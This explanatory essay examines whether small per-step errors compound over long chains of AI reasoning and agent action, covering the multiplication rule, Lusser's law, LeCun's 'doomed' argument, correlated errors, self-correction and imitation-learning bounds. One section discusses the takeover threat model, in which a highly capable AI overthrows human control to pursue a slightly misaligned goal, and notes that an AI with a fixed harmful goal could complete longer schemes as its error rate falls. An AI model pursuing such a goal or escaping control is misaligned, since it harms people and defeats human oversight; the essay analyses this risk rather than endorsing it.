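# Do small errors compound over long chains of AI action and reasoning?

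## What is the argument that small errors compound?

Compounding error is the idea that a system that rarely makes an error at any one step will usually make at least one over a long series of steps. Engineers encountered this problem in machines with many parts, where one failed part can stop the whole machine. In artificial intelligence, it concerns language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to requests by producing more text. People at first mostly asked these models for single replies, but they now also give them tasks that take hours, such as repairing software, and that include hundreds or thousands of steps where an error is possible. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

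Some people conclude from that figure only that longer jobs fail more often. Others also infer that a machine that keeps making errors cannot pursue a goal for long, which would change how advanced AI might be dangerous. The calculation supports the first inference much better than the second.

### Steps, chains of thought and agents

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, one of them is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The text it has already written, including any mistakes, is therefore part of the input for what it writes next.

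Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, they may split a sum into smaller sums, or try an approach and then check it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reasoning system" for an AI that generates such steps before its final output.

An agent also acts. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web or run a program, and the software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the time runs out. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent also makes plans and works "with little to no human oversight". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about AI on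 long tasks, calls the surrounding software the harness and reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's error rate therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

A step is one unit of such a chain, such as a token, a line of reasoning or a tool call, and researchers choose the unit to suit the question. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a step is looking up a number in a list and adding it to a running total. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, where a step is one move. In this puzzle, the player shifts a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks needs at least 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 and twenty take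 1,048,575.

The per-step error rate, written ε, is the probability that a step goes wrong, given that the earlier ones went right. Its value depends on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent needs 200 tokens to write a tool call and gets one call in a hundred wrong. The error rate is 1% per call, or about 0.005% per token if the errors are spread evenly over the tokens. Both rates give the same result for the whole task, as long as the steps are counted in the same unit as the rate. Applying the 1% rate to each token would make the agent seem much less reliable than it is.

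### The multiplication rule

Take a task of n steps that comes out right only if every step does. The first step succeeds with probability 1−ε. Given that success, the second also succeeds with probability 1−ε, so the chance of getting both right is (1−ε)². Each further step multiplies the result by the same factor, and after n steps

P(success) = (1−ε)^n.

A short proof in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds a convenient ceiling: (1−ε)^n is never more than e^(−εn), where e is about 2.718. The reason is that the logarithm of 1−ε is never greater than −ε. For small error rates the two expressions nearly coincide, so what counts is the product εn, the average number of errors in n steps. When that product is 1, the chance of a clean run is about 1/e, or 37%. This is why 37% keeps turning up along the diagonal here:

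| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At a 1% error rate per step, about one run in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the share of error-free runs to 37%.

Researchers often summarise an agent by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To find that length, set (1−ε)^n equal to 1/2 and take logarithms:

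n = ln 2 / −ln(1−ε) ≈ 0.69/ε.

An error rate of 1% gives a length of 69 steps, 0.5% gives 138 and 0.1% gives 693. The length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

A 50% success rate is only one possible threshold. Sinha and colleagues give a general formula for the longest task an agent can complete with success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p = 1−ε is the step accuracy. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the task severely. With errors at 1% per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, but a 90% chance only for tasks of up to ten steps, less than a sixth as long. For a 99% chance, the limit is a single step.

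Sinha and colleagues emphasize a hopeful implication of the same algebra, which is that equal gains in step accuracy add more steps as accuracy nears 100%. Raising step accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% moves the half-success length from 69 steps to 77, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% moves it from about 346 to 693. A test made of short questions would show the same gain of a tenth of a percentage point in both cases. So if the rule holds, progress that looks slow on short tests can accompany rapid growth in the length of task a model can finish.

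Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* quotes Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, as saying that when a model plans over 5,000 steps with a 1% error rate, the 1% "compounds like compound interest". The comparison is apt, since a balance that loses 1% in every period shrinks by this formula. Over 5,000 steps, such a model would make 50 errors on average, and its chance of making none is below one in a thousand billion billion. Meyerson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tests of language models, where a score of 99% usually means that the test is effectively solved. A system with that accuracy per step would typically fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task. It would need an error rate of roughly seven in ten million steps to have an even chance of completing the task.

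### Lusser's law

Reliability engineers knew this rule decades before anyone applied it to language models. They call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the V-1, the German flying bomb of the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) reports that the first ten V-1s all failed, some on the launching pad and others by coming down early in the English Channel, although their builders had taken care to use good parts. Lusser concluded that if a system works only when all its components work, its reliability is the product of theirs, so a system with many reliable parts can still be unreliable.

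Accounts of the discovery differ. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, writes that Lusser presented the law after the war, in the American rocket programme at Huntsville, and that it was probably based on earlier V-1 work by Erich Pieruschka.

By 1952, American missile engineers were already using the numbers now quoted about AI. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components only 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated that for no more than one missile in twenty to fail, each of 50 components would have to be 99.9% reliable.

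The multiplication rule applies to components in series. Carhart pictured them as links in a chain, any one of which could make the missile fail, and contrasted this with a piloted aircraft, which has standby equipment and a copilot. If two guidance systems each work 75% of the time and the second takes over when the first fails, the pair works 94% of the time. Applying the multiplication rule to an AI assumes that its steps, like the missile's parts, have no backups and can't be repaired along the way.

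As Jones tells it, Lusser himself applied the law to the Apollo plans for reaching the Moon, announced that they would fail, and went back to Germany. Apollo 11 landed at the first attempt. Jones reports that conservative failure rates for components had made Apollo's calculated probability of success far too low, and that NASA then gave such calculations less weight. The table above shows how easily this happens. With 10,000 parts, an engineer who puts the failure rate at 0.1% when it is really 0.01% will predict near-certain failure for a machine that works more than a third of the time. Estimates of ε for an AI agent can be wrong in the same way, and a long task magnifies any error in them.

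### Failing more often and losing the goal

The rule implies that long tasks fail more often than short ones. This would hold even if the rule were quite inaccurate, as long as each extra step brings some risk of a mistake that nobody repairs. How fast success falls is much less certain. Sinha and colleagues, who borrow their simplifying assumptions from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, use the rule for intuition and then test models directly. Chen and colleagues regard independent compounding as "a useful null model", a baseline to compare measurements with.

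The inference about goals is roughly that each error takes the agent a little further from what its user intended, until its behaviour has little to do with the original task. On this view, the system drifts and so has no stable goal. This may be true of some systems, but it requires an assumption that isn't in the formula. The formula, (1−ε)^n, gives only the chance that no error has occurred after n steps. It doesn't describe what kind of error comes first or what the agent does afterwards.

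The multiplication rule counts every failed run the same way, even when the failures differ in kind. Suppose an agent is told to book the cheapest flight that lands before noon. In one run it misreads a timetable and books a flight that lands at one o'clock. In another it works through many pages of loyalty offers and ends up choosing flights for the points they earn. The agent was still pursuing the user's goal in the first run, but in the second its behaviour had come to serve a different one. Chen and colleagues also distinguish goal drift, in which the objective itself silently shifts, from a decline in the correctness of actions.

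A failure rate also doesn't show whether the failures have anything in common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. For example, two booking agents could each fail in 63 runs out of 100, one by booking a different unsuitable flight nearly every time and the other by always booking the same airline against instructions. Both would match the 37% success rate that the rule predicts for 100 steps at a 1% error rate per step, but only the second agent's failures give any reason to suspect that it has a consistent aim of its own.

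The distinction matters because the best-known argument about catastrophic AI depends on consistency. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who doubts the argument, set it out in a 2023 essay. In the argument, developers build machines as intelligent as the cleverest people, and then machines far more intelligent. These machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their training gave them. If that goal departs even slightly from human values, the result is disaster, because overthrowing human control is a useful step towards almost any goal. In the stock example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world to do so. Sohl-Dickstein objects that the argument rests on an unstated assumption of "supercoherence", meaning that the machine pursues one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does.

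Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, find the same assumption in the scenario, which requires systems that "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon". Bengio and colleagues list the ability to carry out long-term plans among the capabilities that could let an AI escape human control. If very capable systems lacked stable goals, as Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory predicts, their failures would look more like industrial accidents than a takeover. These failures could still do serious harm, but preventing them would require different work.

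Unreliable execution is less reassuring. An AI with a fixed, harmful goal and a 1% error rate per step would almost certainly fail at a 1,000-step scheme that left no room for mistakes, as it would at a harmless project of the same kind. But it would keep its harmful goal throughout, and each halving of its error rate would double the length of the scheme it could complete half the time.

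## When does multiplying the step success rates give the right answer?

The best-known use of the multiplication rule in AI is Yann LeCun's argument about autoregressive models, which write token by token, as most current large language models (LLMs) do. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, showed a slide with the words "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at MIT in July 2023 (LeCun, 2023) and again at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024).

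The slide shows all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. LeCun writes e for the probability that any token the model produces "takes us outside of the set of correct answers". An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun adds that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

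The version of the slide in LeCun (2025), *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, gives the formula with the bracketed condition "assuming independence of errors". LeCun had already called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The formula depends on four conditions: errors are independent, every step has the same error rate, any error ruins the result, and the length of the chain is fixed. Miranda (2026) names all but the last in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford University website. Miranda accepts the algebra and disputes only whether the conditions hold for the systems people actually run.

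### What counts as an error

LeCun's definition of e counts a token as an error only if it leaves the tree of correct answers, meaning that no correct answer begins with the text written so far. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, then changes it to 56 two lines later. If an answer that contains a correction can still be correct, the "54" never left the tree. On this reading, e is the rate of only those errors that make a correct answer impossible, so the condition that any error ruins the result is true by definition.

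Independence isn't needed on this reading either. The chance of writing n tokens without a fatal error is

(1−e₁)(1−e₂)…(1−eₙ),

where each term uses the probability of leaving the tree at that token, given that the text was still inside it before. This product is correct however the errors depend on one another. It reduces to (1−e)^n if the probability is the same at every token. So the strict version of the argument needs a constant rate of fatal errors, and what it predicts depends on how large that rate is. The slides give no figure for it.

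Published error rates usually count visible mistakes, some of which the model goes on to correct. Putting such a rate into LeCun's formula assumes that no mistake can be corrected. Whether a difference in wording counts as an error also depends on the measure. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, points out that if the measure compares meanings, a paraphrase of the right answer is not an error. Under that measure, the text goes wrong only when its meaning makes the right answer impossible to reach.

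Most people who quote the 37% figure are thinking of ordinary mistakes, at a rate such as 1% per step. All four conditions matter for mistakes of that kind.

### Errors that cluster in the same runs

Suppose a tester knows only how often each step goes wrong, counted over many runs, and that this share is ε for every step. Without knowing which errors occur together, the tester can say only that the chance of an error-free run lies between

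max(0, 1−nε) and 1−ε.

For 100 steps at 1%, that means anywhere from 0 to 99%.

The range is so wide because the number of clean runs depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a 100-step task is run 100 times and each step fails in exactly one run, for 100 errors in total. If all the errors fall in the same run, the other 99 runs are clean. If every run gets one error, no run is clean. If the errors are scattered at random, about 37 runs are clean, which is the rule's answer. The rule therefore underestimates the success rate when errors cluster in the same runs and overestimates it when they are spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

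There are good reasons to expect a language model's errors to cluster. A model that misreads a question at the start may get every later line wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how one wrong choice at an important point can lead to text that is fluent and consistent but wrong, because everything afterwards follows from that choice. Such an answer may contain hundreds of wrong tokens, but it is only one failed answer.

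Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the rule directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list, multiplying long numbers and solving the Towers of Hanoi by a method given in the prompt. If errors in the output were independent and equally likely at each token, accuracy would be (1−r)^length for some fixed error rate r. They report that this formula "does not fit the empirical data well".

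Their explanation starts with attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. On a long input, the model gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and these small inaccuracies add up. The output stays correct until their total crosses a threshold. Because the model uses the same internal settings throughout an answer, a token encoded slightly wrong near the start keeps disturbing later steps, so errors at different steps are correlated.

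From this picture Raju and Netrapalli derive a formula with two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise per token, and the other, q, is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions the output could take. For a task of length c,

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. When q is 1, this is simply the chance that a normally distributed error stays below a fixed threshold while its typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task.

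Gemini 2.5 Pro came very close to that case on one task that required it to start from a number, then repeatedly multiply by one listed number and add another. The fitted values were q = 1.01 and r = 0.000057. The table compares the resulting curve with a multiplication rule that agrees with it at 200 steps.

| Steps | Raju and Netrapalli's curve | Multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 84% |
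| 100 | 81% | 70% |
| 200 | 49% | 49% |
| 400 | 26% | 24% |
| 800 | 13% | 6% |
| 1,600 | 7% | 0.3% |

The curve stays near 100% for longer than it would under the multiplication rule, and later falls more slowly. On long tasks, doubling the length roughly halves the success rate, whereas under the rule it would square the success rate, so 6% would become 0.3%. Applying the rule to this model's success rate at 200 steps would underestimate its success on shorter tasks and, if the curve holds that far, on much longer ones too.

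Raju and Netrapalli's formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results when the model added numbers in the ordinary way. They suspect that the model switched methods as the numbers got longer, because the formula fit again when the prompt specified a method. All eight tasks are mechanical, with one right output and no tools. The results are therefore strong evidence against multiplying the step success rates on such tasks, but weaker evidence about which formula should replace it on other tasks.

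### Easy tasks, hard tasks and key tokens

Errors also cluster when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of a model's tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and half have 1.9%, for an average of 1%. After 500 steps, 61% of the easy runs are free of errors but almost none of the hard ones are, so the overall success rate is 30%. The multiplication rule, applied to the average error rate, gives 0.7%.

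| Steps | Half at 0.1%, half at 1.9% | All at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 53% | 37% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.004% |

The two columns start together because the average error rate on the first step is the same. The hard tasks then fail quickly, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving runs. By step 100, that share is 86%, and the chance of an error at the next step has fallen from 1% to about 0.35%. It keeps falling towards 0.1%, even though no individual task has become safer. A declining failure rate in an agent's records may therefore mean only that the hard tasks failed early.

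In any mixture of tasks with different error rates per step, the average success rate over n steps is at least as high as the rate calculated from the average error rate. This is because (1−ε)^n is a convex function of the error rate ε when n is greater than 1, meaning that its graph curves upwards. With enough very easy tasks in the mixture, the decay isn't exponential. For example, if error rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, the success rate after n steps is about 1/(1 + 0.01n), which is still 9% at 1,000 steps.

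A mixture of difficulties can't explain the flat start of Raju and Netrapalli's curves, though. In a mixture, the chance of error is highest at the beginning, but their models hardly ever failed on short tasks and then failed much more often as tasks got longer. Their threshold explains this pattern.

LeCun's view of where models fail implies a mixture of error rates. When Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun replied that developers can train a system to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that there is a "very, very long tail" of others on which it will produce nonsense. He may well be right, but a model that does well on most questions and badly on unusual ones doesn't have a constant error rate, and its average success falls more slowly with length than (1−e)^n. The higher average doesn't help a user with one of the unusual questions.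 At an error rate of 1.9% per step, that user's chance of getting through 500 steps is below one in ten thousand.

Differences in error rate between the steps of a single task have a much smaller effect. If a 100-step task has an error rate of 0.1% on 90 steps and 9.1% on the other ten, the average is again 1%. The chance of an error-free run is then 35%, slightly lower than the 37% when all steps have the same error rate. Concentrating the risk in a few steps therefore doesn't by itself make a long task easier to finish.

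This matters for the argument of Arbuzov and colleagues, who divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, where the model must make a real decision such as a factual claim or a logical connection, and the rest, which grammar and context largely determine. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k),

and they expect the error rate on the ordinary tokens, e_non, to approach zero as context accumulates. What then matters is how many key tokens a longer answer contains. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, so that it succeeds 40% of the time. For an answer ten times as long, the forecast depends almost entirely on how k grows:

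| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 10,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| As the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| As the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| Not at all | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than the answer. Their main evidence is that about 5–10% of tokens were key in several studies. But if that share stays the same as answers get longer, their model belongs in the top row, where decay is still exponential, only at a lower rate. They also cite a system that discards 99% of its earlier text and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result shows how much text a model needs to keep in view, but a long answer could still require many decisions, each based on very little text. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one test, and that they fitted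 no curves to data. Some long answers plausibly need few decisions, such as a report that repeats one finding in many forms, but a long proof or program probably requires new decisions throughout.

### Errors that the model repairs

Suppose a model makes errors at 1% of steps but repairs 90% of them before they affect the result. The effective error rate is then 0.1%, so the model can take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The success rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, because one error in ten still makes the task fail.

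A different model of repair removes the decay altogether. Let the system be either on track or off track. At each step it leaves the track with probability 0.01 if it is on it, and returns with probability 0.1 if it is off. Writing p for the chance of being on track, the chance one step later is

0.99p + 0.1(1−p).

This equals p when p = 0.1/0.11, or 91%. A system that starts on track has a 94% chance of being on track after ten steps and a 91% chance after fifty. The chance then stays at 91% because spells on track last 100 steps on average and spells off track last ten, so the system spends ten-elevenths of its time on track.

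The chance that such a system never goes off track in n steps is still 0.99^n, so multiplying the step success rates gives the right answer for error-free runs. But the chance of an error-free run is the wrong measure if people care only about where the run ends, as with a proof that someone will read only in its final form. It may be the right measure for a series of bank transfers, where one wrong payment could make the whole run a failure.

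The 91% also depends on every error being reversible. If one in a hundred departures from the correct path is permanent, a permanent one occurs about once in 11,000 steps, and success again declines exponentially, though far more slowly than if 1% of steps caused permanent failure. And if errors make later ones more likely, as in the simple model in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, recovery may become harder the longer the system has been off track.

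Commenters on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong forum post, mainly disagreed about whether language models can repair their own errors. One commenter, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, thought the matter was trivial, because a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with a right one. Its chance of being wrong rises and then falls, so error doesn't simply build up with length.

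*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that when a prompt began by stating that Mark Zuckerberg was the CEO of Apple, a version of Llama 3 continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. In other attempts, it carried on with the false statement. The example shows that a model can correct an error, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, and an error written into the prompt by someone else may be easier for a model to spot than one it made itself.

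Some researchers still start from LeCun's premise. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". The model can't remove a token it has produced, but a later sentence can correct the error, which is enough if only the final answer counts. An agent that has sent an email to the wrong person can't unsend it by writing a correction.

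Some errors are also corrected without ever appearing in the text. At each step, a model computes a list of continuous numbers and uses them to select one token from a fixed vocabulary. If the numbers are slightly off, the model usually still selects the right token and passes it on without the inaccuracy. Raju and Netrapalli regard this rounding as a form of error correction and think it explains the near-perfect accuracy on short tasks.

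A LessWrong user called Razied, whose defence of LeCun the post quotes at length, argues that text written by people doesn't teach models to repair their own errors, because people don't make the mistakes peculiar to models. For example, when a model playing chess wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, it makes a mistake that chess books don't contain. It then continues as if the statement were true, and moves further from anything it saw in training. Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of models' mistakes with human corrections, many times larger than the internet.

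The post replies that a model might learn a general habit of correction from far fewer examples, but calls this speculation. Another answer is that people needn't write the corrections. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun notes that programs and mathematical proofs can be run and checked, so developers can design a system that rates its own outputs and learns from the ratings. Such a system trains on its own text, including its mistakes. This helps less in subjects where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

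Even an error that nobody repairs may do little damage. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo a mistake. Majumdar proves that accumulated error still has an upper bound when each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts, which he takes to be typical of computer code. When distant parts depend on one another, as the rhymes and images of a poem do, the error has a lower bound instead. A perfect checker that steps in from time to time reduces the error.

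Miranda proposes an experiment to settle whether models repair their errors. A model would write proofs of increasing length, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, would mark each step as valid or invalid. The results would show whether the multiplication rule or a two-state model with repair fits the success rates better. If the two-state model fits better, Miranda argues that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, and that there is less reason to abandon autoregressive models. The post includes no results.

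### Chains whose length varies

The formula treats the number of steps, n, as given, but a model usually decides how many steps to take as it goes. If n varies for reasons unrelated to errors, this has an effect similar to mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all runs take ten steps and half take 190, for an average of 100. At a 1% error rate per step, 53% of runs finish without an error, compared with 37% if every run took 100 steps.

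Often, though, the number of steps depends on the errors. An agent that runs into trouble takes extra steps to try again, look things up and test its work. Its longest runs may then fail most often because of the trouble that lengthened them, which would make length look more harmful than it is.

Adding steps can also raise the success rate, even though in the formula each one is another chance to fail. If checks lengthen a 100-step task to 150 steps but cut the rate of unrepaired errors from 1% to 0.1% per step, the success rate rises from 37% to 86%.

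A model can sometimes avoid a long chain of steps by writing a program. Raju and Netrapalli remark that language models can easily write programs to solve the tasks in their tests. A twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi takes about a million moves, but a program that solves it needs only a few lines. An error in those lines would still ruin the result, but the model has far fewer places to make one than if it wrote out every move.

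### What is left of LeCun's claim

LeCun now relies less on the formula. It doesn't appear in the slides for *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), an April lecture at Brown University, though the advice there to anyone interested in human-level AI is still "don't work on LLMs". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun telling the audience that large language models are not the future of AI. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun lists three limitations of such models: they can't predict the details of the physical world, they lack an internal model of the world to plan with, and training them on every question someone might ask is too expensive. The list doesn't include exponential decay, and all three criticisms could be right even if (1−e)^n described language model failures poorly.

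LeCun also tells Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". This makes his argument much narrower. If "pure" means a model that writes one answer straight through with nothing to check it, the formula is more accurate, but many of the systems people use for long tasks don't work that way.

LeCun's preferred alternative is a world model, which predicts how an action will change the state of the world. To plan several actions ahead, it must use each prediction as input for the next, so the Brown slides describe it as "applied auto-regressively". Sawtell-Rickson objects that an imperfect world model will accumulate errors too. It would also predict in continuous numbers, so it would lack the rounding to whole tokens. LeCun's design can shorten the chain, because higher levels of the model predict further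 ahead in less detail. A plan for travelling from New York to Paris can begin with reaching the airport and leave the individual movements for later. But a language model can also plan in outline before filling in the details.

Producing one token at a time also doesn't seem to be the root cause of false statements, though LeCun wrote on his slide that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, derives lower limits on the rate of such errors without assuming that models predict the next word, so a model that didn't work token by token could still make them.

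One argument for decay doesn't depend on the formula. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter shows that if a model's choice of next token differs from that of human writers by any fixed amount, its texts become exponentially less probable as samples of human writing as they get longer. The model must therefore work with text that is less and less like its training data. The post's author replies that a text can be improbable in this sense and still be true and coherent. That seems right, since two good novelists with different habits would also diverge in this way. But a model may still fail to cope with unfamiliar text. When the commenter played chess with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, it made legal and decent moves until about 30 moves in, when it lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

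If a system has some minimum rate of fatal errors, however small, and nothing lowers that rate during the run, its chance of success goes to zero as the task gets longer. This applies to world models and people as much as to language models. The practical question is how long a task has to be before the decay matters, and LeCun concedes in his Brown slides that AI can already write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that gets 10,000-token answers right half the time can't be making fatal errors on much more than 0.007% of tokens, however many other mistakes it makes and corrects along the way.

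## How can one mistake make the next more likely?

The multiplication rule applies the same error rate to every step. But an error can change the conditions for the next step, and the system may be much less reliable in those conditions than in ordinary ones. Researchers first worked out the consequences for robots and game-playing programs that learn by copying an expert.

### Copying an expert

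In imitation learning, a program learns from records of an expert's actions to predict what the expert would do in each situation. Suppose the expert is a good driver and the program is learning to steer. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their records contain hardly any examples of steering back from the verge. If the program lets the car drift there, it has few examples to draw on and is more likely to steer wrongly again. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this mismatch between training and use.

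Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let the task have T steps, let each step cost at most 1, and let ε be the program's average error rate in the situations the expert meets. Until its first error, the program has done what the expert would have done, so it meets the same situations. Its chance of making a first error somewhere in the run is therefore at most εT. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, which costs no more than T. On average, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most

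εT × T = εT².

The table shows the average number of wrong steps at an error rate of 0.1%, first for a program whose errors don't affect one another and then for one that gets nothing right after its first error.

| Steps | Errors don't affect one another | Every step after the first error is wrong | Upper limit, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

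Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by 10 in the first case and by about 90 in the second. Growth in the second case slows on longer tasks because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the total number of steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it has to use its own previous output, compared with one if errors at the same rate were independent.

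These results concern the number of wrong steps. Even in the worst case, the chance of a run with no errors is still (1−ε)^T, because the feedback starts only after a first mistake. The feedback matters for tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes, since those mistakes lead to many more.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns from the expert's own runs. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert provides the action they would have taken in each situation the program reaches. The program trains again on the old and new examples, and the cycle repeats. If a steering program drifts to the edge of the road in one round, it trains on examples of how to steer back before the next.

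Their proof compares mixed runs, in which the program controls the first few steps and the expert does the rest. Giving the program one more step adds to the cost only if its action there differs from the expert's. Let ε now be the average rate of such differences in the situations the program itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Handing over all T steps, one at a time, adds at most

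u × ε × T.

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. This is plausible on a wide, empty road. But a single wrong turn beside a cliff may ruin the rest of the drive, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger also needs an expert available to label new situations, and a program that can imitate the expert well in all of them. The number of training rounds required by the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

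### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how well a program performs after learning only from a given number of complete expert demonstrations. They found that under certain conditions it needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one.

The result depends on how the program learns. Under the logarithmic loss, its penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a demonstration, the penalties measure how probable the program considered the whole run, which lets the proof control entire runs and not only single steps. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the program's average shortfall is at most proportional to

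R × log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that the program could have learned. The length of the task doesn't appear.

For the shortfall not to grow with the length of the task, the expert's policy must be among those the program could learn, the program must use the same policy throughout the run, and the maximum total reward must not depend on the task's length. A task that gives one point for finishing meets the last condition. If every step can earn a point, the maximum total reward R equals the number of steps T, and the shortfall grows linearly with T. If the program also has to learn a separate policy for each step, the growth is quadratic. Using the same policy throughout helps because a longer demonstration contains more examples of it, so the program's error rate falls as the task gets longer.

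Foster and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as runs got longer. In simplified tests with text, length had little effect, though the results were less clear-cut. The conditions for their guarantee partly fit language models, which learn to predict text with the logarithmic loss and use the same network for every token. But the guarantee also assumes that the model can match its demonstrators exactly, which is unlikely when they are human writers, and that the demonstrations are as long as the task. It doesn't cover a model that learned from short documents and then works for days.

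Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when an expert sometimes chooses between actions at random and every step earns a reward. Even then, growth can be linear if mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

### When errors grow exponentially

Compounding is worse when actions are continuous, such as the exact angle of a robot's joint. A program imitating an expert can perfectly match a choice between left and right, but it will nearly always be slightly off when it chooses an angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error that grew by 5% at each step would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

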